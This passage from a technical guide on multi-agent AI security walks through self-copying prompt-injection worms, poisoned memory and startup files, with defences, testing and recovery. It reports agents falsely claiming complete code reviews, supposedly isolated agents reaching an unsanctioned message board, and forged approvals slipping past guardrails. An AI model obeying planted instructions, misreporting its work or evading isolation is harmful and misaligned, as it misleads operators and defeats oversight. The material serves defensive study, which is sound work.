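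*Inference.* Agents should label their inferences, but a model that mistakes a guess for a fact will also mislabel it. A safer default is to treat every statement from a model as an inference until a check confirms it. Like the source labels on memory entries, this label will probably do little unless software also restricts what agents can do with claims marked as inferences.

*Independent verification* was the most effective single control in Jamshidi's tests under attack. It cut the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 8.9%, while giving less weight to unreliable agents cut it to 9.7% and excluding them cut it to 10.4%. All three together cut it to 7.2%. But when Jamshidi made 30% of the verifier's decisions wrong, the combined defence did no better than no defence. To check the transit claim, the shop should ask for the courier's depot scan, since a second model would only reread the email.

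An unchecked claim could go to the one agent that can check it, but not into shared memory as a fact or into a decision about money. The success of Balanced mode suggests that the shop can save effort by checking claims mainly where many agents will read them. The shop would then check a claim when the records agent saves it for general use, not every time two agents exchange a message.

### Auditing changes in belief

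These controls can still miss a claim that gains authority through many small changes. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose checking every change to what a system treats as true. They use "belief" to mean a stored, evidence-based commitment that guides action, and they don't claim that models believe things as people do.

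In their design, a model first proposes a change and lists its evidence. The software then traces each source to its origin and treats sources with the same origin as one dependency. Finally, it accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records the reason. The largest permitted change in the strength of a belief is

*B* = *η* *Q* (1 − *u*) (1 − *r*)

*Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* the uncertainty about the claim, and *r* the degree to which the message relies on pressure, such as urgency or repetition. All three range from 0 to 1, and *η* sets the scale. Suppose the transit claim has strength 0.4 and the refund agent tries to raise it to 0.9. With *η* = 1, *Q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5 and *r* = 0, the limit on the increase is 0.3, so the strength rises only to 0.7. A separate check compares the total strength with all the evidence so far, which should stop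 further copies of the note from raising the strength again.

The researchers tested a prototype with GPT-4o-mini in four-round cases that included repeated claims from one source and gradual changes of meaning. The agent alone accepted 74 of 240 unsafe changes. A list of approved sources reduced this to 24, and the full system to none, without blocking any of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared origins and accumulated strength, the number returned to 74. They removed both checks together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

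The test cases were all attacks rather than honest mistakes, and they closely matched what the system checks for. They also didn't include forged source records. An agent could cause a similar problem by accidentally citing the wrong email, because the software would then accurately trace the claim to a source that doesn't support it.

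## Stopping instructions that copy themselves between agents

An innocent error spreads only if agents happen to repeat it. A planted instruction can also order every agent that reads it to pass it on, so one hostile email could affect agents the attacker has never contacted. Researchers call such an instruction a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. A worm needs three things:

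1. *Entry.* An agent reads the text and follows it.
2. *A place to persist.* The text stays in a file, a memory entry or a conversation until the agent next writes something for others.
3. *A channel.* The agent puts a working copy into something that another agent reads.

In the shop, a self-copying instruction could enter through a stranger's email and persist in shared memory. It could then spread through channels such as the refund queue, the questions to the courier and the replies to customers, some of whom may have agents that read their mail.

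### When copies multiply

A simple product gives the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates:

*R* = *c* × *a* × *d*

Here *c* is the number of agents a carrier reaches per day, *a* is the share of them that accept the instruction and can pass it on, and *d* is the number of days before someone removes the instruction. The number of carriers tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to shrink if it is below 1.

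Suppose each carrier reaches four agents a day, a quarter of them accept, and removal takes three days. *R* is then 4 × 0.25 × 3 = 3, so one carrier leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If the operators limit each agent to two contacts a day and remove the instruction within a day, *R* falls to 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. One carrier then leads to an average of one more in total before the worm dies out.

The model assumes that all agents are alike, that every contact is with an agent that doesn't yet carry the instruction, and that copies never degrade. It also leaves out chance and reinfection from old files after cleanup. For a system as small as the shop's, *R* matters less than the first copy, because the shop could lose money as soon as the instruction spreads from the intake agent to the refund agent.

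### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Technion and Intuit demonstrated a worm called Morris II in 2024. IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진* explains that they tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. An email containing a hostile instruction entered the database that an email assistant searched when it wrote replies. When the assistant retrieved that email, it put personal data and a copy of the instruction into its reply, which could infect the recipient's assistant. Another version hid the instruction in an image. The researchers worked under controlled conditions and didn't test any public email assistant.

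*Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, showed in the same year that instructions could also spread between models that message each other directly. That attack didn't persist from one session to the next, as Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, but the worms of 2026 do.

### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) describes a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The researchers tested five models and three routes into the agent: a web page, a direct message, and a skill package (add-on instructions that users share). A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text in its startup file, carried out the planted action after a restart, and later included the text in an ordinary reply.

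| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Persistence helped the attacker. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the repeats raised DeepSeek's rate from 54% to 78%.

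The researchers also followed chains of up to five hops from agent to agent. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skill packages and 4.1 through web pages, which deliver the same text every time. Chains through direct messages averaged only 3.0 hops, because each model reworded the instruction and weakened it. An adapted version of the worm worked on a second framework, Hermes Agent, in 57% of 60 trials.

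All the OpenClaw agents ran on one machine with default settings and exchanged messages over a simulated channel. Zhang and colleagues expect real worms to spread more slowly, because real channels carry other traffic and people might notice a strange request.

They also projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents if each carrier reached five others per cycle. With 5% of carriers cleaned up each cycle, the share of agents carrying the worm settled at 95% to 97%. With half cleaned up, it settled at 37% to 58%. These figures aren't a forecast, because the five contacts per cycle are an assumption.

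The projection does show that the timing of cleanup matters. Suppose a carrier reaches one agent per cycle, 63% accept, and operators clean up half the carriers each cycle. If cleanup follows each round of sending, a carrier sends for two rounds on average and *R* is 1.26. If cleanup comes first, a carrier sends for only one round on average, *R* is 0.63 and the worm dies out. The second case matches the threshold that Zhang and colleagues use. A check before an agent sends anything is therefore more effective than the same check afterwards.

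### A worm that crossed platforms

In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported tests of three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. In isolated test systems connected to Slack and Telegram, one message started a three-hop chain on each framework. Another three-hop chain crossed from one framework to another. None of the chains needed human action after the first message.

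The attack worked 100% of the time with both models the researchers tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But both models are old, and the researchers don't say how many trials they ran, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

The researchers also switched off permissions one at a time in one of the frameworks. Removing messaging stopped the instruction from spreading but not from persisting, and removing file writing did the reverse. Blocking both stopped the worm but left the agent unable to do its normal work.

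### Files that load at every start

Many agents automatically load files containing their role, rules and memories at the start of each session. If someone adds text to one of these files, the agent will read it in later sessions alongside the operator's own instructions.

Restarting the agent makes it read the planted text again from its startup file. In each of 90 AgentWorm trials, the text was still in that file after five restarts.

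Some frameworks also wake the agent at intervals to check a task file, which lets the worm keep spreading when nobody is using the agent. The software loads this file as part of the user's request. Zha and Wang found that planted text worked better in files loaded this way than in files loaded as background instructions, though they give no figures for the difference. Of the 31 vulnerable files and other stores they found across the three frameworks, 26 were loaded as part of the user's request.

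### Shared documents can carry a worm too

A worm can spread between agents that don't exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants whose users passed documents to each other. An assistant read a document containing a malicious instruction and saved the instruction in its private memory. When its user later asked for an unrelated document, the assistant inserted the instruction there, and the next person's assistant found it.

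The researchers ran three simulated groups of 30 assistants, and each group started with three hostile documents. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It sometimes spread through chains eight hops long. In 36 smaller groups that started with one hostile document each, the attack reached an average of 38% of assistants running Luna.

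These rates depended on an outside service run by the attacker. The instruction told assistants to send each new document to this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full instruction. Without the service, the complete instruction took hold in only 21% of assistants, though the researchers tested this version on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Blocking uploads to unknown addresses would therefore make the attack much weaker but might not stop it.

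The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model. Tuning it for Luna took 4,002 test jobs. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, so the Grok result is weak evidence that Grok is safe.

A few assistants and documents caused most of the infections. The most active fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, while just over half infected no others. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the next hostile document could infect it again. In the spread condition, *d* therefore has to include the time infected documents stay in circulation.

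### What has happened outside laboratories

The closest case involves a real product, Microsoft Copilot for Word. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Håkon Måløy hid an instruction in a document and Copilot copied it into new documents based on the first. Microsoft confirmed the problem in March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed, and it remained open when Måløy published his findings.

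In September, OpenAI disclosed that its automated testing system had found instructions that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied these instructions into emails, files and Slack messages, but only with simulated tools. Each of OpenAI's examples showed one agent making a copy, but none showed a second agent picking it up.

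*Behind the Prompt* (2026) found content related to prompt injection in 1.5% of AI agents' posts in online communities. Some of those posts may only have discussed the technique, and the count doesn't show whether any reader passed an instruction on.

None of these three reports describes a worm spreading through a chain of real users' agents. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an infected agent can keep doing its normal work and its owner may never look at its startup file.

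### Which defences break which link

Read-only startup files remove the worm's best place to persist. The closest test of this defense is AgentWorm's sandbox, which discarded all of an agent's file changes at the end of the session. The sandbox cut the attack's success from 65% to zero across four models. Restricting the commands agents could run stopped the planted actions, but agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Written rules telling agents not to change their own startup files reduced success only to 37%.

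Few operators seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found it in none of the 82 public configuration files they could read, although public files may not be typical. Even if startup files are read-only, the worm can persist elsewhere, such as in shared memory and ordinary documents.

Separating agents into groups limits how far a worm can spread if the separation covers files as well as messages. But the separation can fail without anyone noticing. In an incident that METR (2026) investigated, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found an unsanctioned message board and used it to communicate.

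Limits on message rates lower *c*, but they achieve little if cleanup is slow. With AgentWorm's average acceptance of 63% and 5% of carriers cleaned up per cycle, an agent remains a carrier for 20 cycles on average. One new contact per cycle would then give an *R* of 12.6, so keeping *R* below 1 would require a limit of about one new contact every 13 cycles. Such a limit also wouldn't stop instructions from spreading through a single document that 14 assistants open, but it can still give people more time to respond.

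Giving agents different models lowers the average acceptance rate, though perhaps by less than one would hope. If half the agents ran MiniMax and half ran Kimi, the average in AgentWorm's tests would be 62%, close to the average for all five models. A mixture might do better against an attack tuned to one model, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* didn't test this because it used the same model for every assistant in a group.

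Checking memories before saving them can also help. In the same study, an existing classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The attack wasn't designed to get past this classifier, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### Controlling what re-enters the context

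Zha and Wang's own defence, RTW-A, aims to block one sequence of events:

untrusted text enters a file → a model reads the file → the model takes a risky action

Risky actions include running commands, messaging other agents and changing shared state. Software outside the model enforces these rules:

1. Agents can't change the startup files that define their identity and rules.
2. The software labels a file as tainted if an outsider supplied it or an agent wrote it after reading untrusted text.
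3. A model can't read a tainted file while it is able to take risky actions. Ordinary programs can still process the file and return a limited result, such as "valid" or "invalid".
4. New memories wait in a separate store until the software has checked their format, source, scope, authority and expiry date. Free-form instructions fail this check.
5. An agent that has to read outside text, such as an email, loses its risky actions or needs approval for each one. It gets them back only after a fresh start, or after something other than the model has cleared the text.

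The researchers prove that under these rules no attacker's text can complete the sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof makes four assumptions: the software controls every relevant read and risky action, labels survive between sessions, the system starts from a verified clean state, and no model can clear its own text. Given these assumptions, the proof is short because the rules forbid each way of completing the sequence. Meeting the assumptions in a real system is harder, since one unlabelled file or one tool that bypasses the checks could let a worm spread.

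Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on only one of the three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they give no trial counts or measurements of delay. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that involves no risky action, such as a false summary that misleads the user.

Applied strictly, the fifth rule would stop the shop's refunds, because the intake agent couldn't send anything to the refund queue after reading a customer's email. The shop could solve this with a fixed format, as Fides does, so that only a checked order number, an item and a type of complaint from a set list go into the queue. A message such as "Order 5514, lamp, damaged" would get through, but the format would leave no room for an instruction that copies itself.

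## Testing, monitoring and recovery

A correctly designed control can still fail in use, as MemClaw's access rule did when an agent fetched another group's item. The shop therefore has to test its agents together, in a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy payments server.

### One fault at each boundary

Testers can use the map of trust boundaries as a list of tests. At each boundary, they run the same task twice, once unchanged and once with a single fault or harmless marker added, such as a nonsense phrase that should never leave a certain customer's file. Because only one thing changes between the runs, a difference in the outcome is much easier to explain.

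| Boundary | Fault or marker | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email to intake agent | A false time limit with a nonsense phrase in it | The phrase never appears among the shop's rules |
| One customer's file to another customer's case | A nonsense phrase in the first file | The phrase never enters the context window for the second case |
| Intake agent to refund queue | The same claim twice | One payment |
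| Records agent to shared memory | Two changes to one note at the same moment | Both changes survive |
| Shared memory to refund agent | The old 30-day rule | The payments server applies the 14-day rule |
| Courier to refund agent | A damage report without a scan date | The software fetches the report again or holds the claim |
| Payments server to refund agent | A lost confirmation | The software looks up the key and doesn't pay again |
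| Payments server's tool list to refund agent | A changed description | The client withholds the tool |
| Manager's grant to payments server | Withdrawal just before payment | The server refuses to pay |

For each run, the tester records four things:

- *Task success.* The right customer received the right answer and amount.
- *Harmful actions.* The system did something it shouldn't have, such as paying without a grant, even if it later corrected this.
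- *Silent failures.* The result was wrong, but nobody got an error or a warning.
- *Loss of normal function.* The system refused or delayed a legitimate claim. Measuring this takes clean runs with each control on and off.

The evidence should come from the dummy server's records and the contents of memory, not from the agents' own reports. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

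Two clean runs can also differ, because a model's output varies. The tester therefore needs several runs of each kind, and should compare the clean runs with each other to see how much they vary. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same random seeds for every version of a system, so that each version faces matched fault conditions.

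Tests should cover crashes at several moments. *UndoBench* (2026) lists five: before an action starts, while it is under way, after it takes effect but before the confirmation arrives, after the confirmation arrives but before the agent saves it, and during an attempt to reverse the action. A lost confirmation caused the double refund on order 7240. Wang and colleagues report that simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of UndoBench's trials.

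### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the system passes every trial of one test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a 1% failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 trials if the plan allows one failure. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good would overstate the confidence. At the same confidence level, ten passes out of ten show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

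Each of the nine tests in the table needs its own 299 trials, for a total of 2,691. Changing the model or the instructions would require a new set of trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Running each of 10 claims 30 times gives 300 trials, but a claim that fails once is more likely to fail again. If the correlation between runs of the same claim is 0.2, the usual correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent trials. That is enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 7%. Testing more claims is therefore better than repeating the same ones.

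The 1% figure applies only to cases like those in the test, and an attacker looks for other cases. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a filter, a test of 299 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 97% of the time. An attacker could find it by trying variations on a similar agent, then reuse it. The shop also needs tests by people who know its defences and can revise their attacks. Those tests can find weaknesses, but they can't establish a failure rate for attacks nobody has thought of.

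### Following one request through the system

When a test fails, the shop has to find out where the failure began. A trace is a record of the operations in one request. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call, with its timing and result. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present llmmas-otel, which adds traces to an existing multi-agent system. For the $80 lamp claim, tracing could work like this:

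1. When the email arrives, software creates a trace identifier. The intake agent's run gets a span, and each model call gets a smaller span inside it.
2. The message to the refund queue carries the trace identifier and the identifier of the sending span. The refund agent's software uses them to link its own run to the intake agent's, even if it starts an hour later.
3. When the records agent saves a note, software stores the trace identifier with it, along with a list of the items in the agent's context window.
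4. The payment call records the tool, arguments, grant and idempotency key. The payments server logs the same key, so the shop can match the two records.

llmmas-otel covers messages, model calls and tool calls, so the shop would have to add the memory links itself. They matter because a run that reads the note a month later belongs to a different trace, and only the identifier stored with the note connects the two.

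### What the testing tools can do

llmmas-otel can also inject faults at the points it records. It can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, and it can make model and tool calls slow down, time out or return malformed output. It can't yet inject memory faults.

Seyedghorban and colleagues ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition and measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the injected delay. In a two-agent demo, delaying one message by a second produced an average amplification of 1.3. In ChatDev, a larger team of programming agents, the average was 59.2 but the median was 6.6, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation between runs.

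*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a testing system that runs between an agent and its MCP tools. The system records every tool response in a clean run, then replays the run with one response changed. The developer can add a fix and inject the same fault again. Once the agent departs from the clean run, its new calls go to the real tools, so the developer should use read-only or sandboxed servers.

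AgentCheck includes 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Five combinations of model and agent software passed between 77 and 105 of them:

| Type of fault | Examples | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Timeout, refused permission | 92% |
| Bad data | Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 47.5% |
| Attacks | Hidden instruction, false claim | 92% |

The agents usually handled error messages but often accepted bad data. When AgentCheck replaced India's current population with the 2011 census figure, three of the five agents presented it as current, although the response they received included the year.

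Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, and its score on refused permissions by the same amount. The test overstates the benefit of retrying, because AgentCheck changes only one response and the repeated call gets the real one. A real server would probably refuse permission again. Retrying didn't help with outdated data, where the score went from 4 to 3. Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed fix applies only to the fault tested and doesn't mean the agent is safe.

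### Finding a fault from its trace

Operators of a running system don't know in advance which fault to look for. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models could diagnose faults from traces. It used five applications whose agents communicate over A2A and call tools over MCP. Each application ran five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, which produced 275 traces. Five models then received the traces with the fault labels removed.

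The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It picked the right component 31% of the time, and got both the fault and the component right 22% of the time. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had failed, but in only 1 of 25 where a guardrail (a check that approves or blocks a request) had been bypassed. A forged approval looks like a real one in the trace, so the models usually reported no fault.

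Giving the models a clean trace of the same task for comparison raised one model's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points, but it didn't help the models detect bypassed guardrails.

These were general-purpose models with no training for the job, and the study didn't test simple rules. DeepSeek's top three guesses included repeated-call loops in only 2 of 25 cases, though a few lines of ordinary code could catch them by counting identical calls. The shop should use such rules for loops, delays and errors. To guard against a forged approval, the payments server should check the grant itself.

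The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens. Condensing each span to one line cut the cost of running DeepSeek on all 275 traces from $16.45 to $1.91, with similar accuracy.

### Runs that pass their tests and still fail

A system can pass its functional tests and still be insecure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues reported on programming tasks done by seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 traces, the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure. The agents had left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of these cases, introduced a new weakness in 30.6%, and added an inadequate protection in 21.2%.

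Bai and colleagues found that reviewing agents rarely flagged the flaw in the 170 confirmed failures. In one case, the planning agent left out the requirement to keep file access within a safe folder, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked only whether the code worked. Reviewing agents probably catch more flaws than this finding suggests, because a flaw that was fixed after a reviewer caught it wouldn't be among the 170.

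The 170 failures are 16.5% of the traces, but this isn't a general failure rate. The researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, used one old model, and manually reviewed only the 252 results that their automatic checks had flagged. The study also concerns flaws in finished code, so its rate isn't comparable with the silent message failures that Zhou and colleagues measured. The study suggests that the shop's refund test should check whether the claim was valid as well as whether the money arrived.

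In November, Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to identify the earliest error that led to each failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on long tasks. The errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of two collections of runs. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response fully removed an error, often because the new plan relied on the same false belief.

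The model also judged which controls could have detected and reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task, its limits and what counts as success | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| Source records for stored facts | 38% |

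These judgements are about old runs, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. People had labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those 88. Every run had failed, so the study can't show how often agents correct their errors and succeed.

In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This finding didn't depend on the model's judgement. Test records should therefore identify the component that produced each result.

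### Recovering from one poisoned entry

Suppose the shop finds that, before it added a time-limit check at payment, it refunded $80 for a lamp delivered 40 days earlier. The refund agent had relied on N1, a note containing the false 60-day limit from a customer's email. Agents had derived three more items from N1: a summary of the lamp rules (N2), a procedure for late claims (N3) and the decision to pay (N4). Another late claim is still in the queue.

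The manager first suspends outgoing actions (payments, emails and questions to the courier) at the servers that carry them out, because telling the agents to stop might not affect a run already in progress. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends making shared storage read-only at the start and preserving logs and memory for the investigation.

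Next, the manager revokes the credentials of the refund and records agents, along with any unused payment grants. Separate credentials let the manager stop one agent without affecting the rest. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway revoked three attacking agents' access when they used a decoy credential, and refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept access. But a legitimate agent that already had the correct key also used the decoy and lost its access.

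The shop then quarantines N1 in a store that agents can't read, because marking it invalid isn't enough to stop agents from using it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested five memory systems, and none enforced revocation in every case. Two returned both a revoked policy and its replacement, with the revoked one ranked higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Planted text can also reach an agent without appearing in the main search results. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a harmless fact brought in a linked record that contained the planted text. The shop should therefore check the whole context window of a test run.

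Software finds everything derived from N1 by following the stored links forwards. Suppose N1 was in the context window of four runs, which saved seven items. All seven go into quarantine until someone checks them. The check shows that N2, N3 and N4 rely on the 60-day limit and the other four are unrelated. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a signature identifies an item's writer but not its sources, so signatures alone wouldn't find these items. If the links are missing, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspicious memories, partly by estimating how much each contributed to the harm.

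In a test with 30 poisoned entries, *memorywire* compared seven clean-up procedures. The score combined removing poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from returning. Deleting entries by their recorded source scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, while detectors that looked only at content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove a hostile instruction from an otherwise genuine note without destroying the note, so a person has to review such cases. The same developers built the tool and the benchmark, so the exact scores need independent confirmation.

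The shop can now deal with each item:

| Item | Action |
|---|---|
| N1, the false limit | Keep it in quarantine as evidence |
| N2, the summary | Write it again from the manager's approved rules |
| N3, the procedure | Delete it from the agents' memory |
| N4, the decision | Keep it in the accounts, where agents can't use it as a precedent |
| The $80 refund | Ask the customer to return it, or accept the loss |
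| The confirmation email | Send a correction |
| The queued claim | Cancel its grant and assess it again under the 14-day rule |

Restoring last week's backup would also remove N1, but it would erase genuine notes saved since then. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In another 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The shop must never roll back the payments server's record of idempotency keys, or its agents could pay old claims again.

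Some outside effects are easier to reverse than others. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each tool with another that reverses its effect, such as one that cancels a flight booking. But the shop can't simply take the $80 back from the customer's card, and an honest customer who was told about a 60-day limit may have a fair complaint. If the customer agrees to repay, that payment needs its own idempotency key. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to correct. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any form of rollback.

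The manager reconciles the remaining tasks by checking the outcome of each one with the system responsible for it. If a payment has no confirmation, the payments server can look it up by its key. The courier's agent can finish a damage report it has already started, and the shop can hold the report until its agents resume. The manager then issues new credentials, repeats the false-limit test and restores permissions in stages, with payments last.

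### What logs can't recover

Logs can show that N1 was in the refund agent's context window, but not that it caused the payment. The shop can rerun the decision several times without N1. If the agent refuses the claim in most of those runs, N1 probably caused the payment, but this is an estimate because the model's output varies.

Missing message text may also be impossible to recover. llmmas-otel can store a short preview of a message and a hash of the full text. The hash can confirm that a surviving copy is identical, but investigators can't rebuild a lost message from it. Keeping every message in full would preserve more evidence, but also more private customer data and more planted instructions. An agent helping with the investigation could follow one of those instructions, so it shouldn't be able to take external actions.

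The shop's logs also cover only its own systems, so they can't show whether the courier's agent saved the 60-day claim or whether a customer's assistant passed it on. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that such outside effects can remain after a system reverses its own action. No log can establish whether the lamp was already cracked when the customer opened the box.
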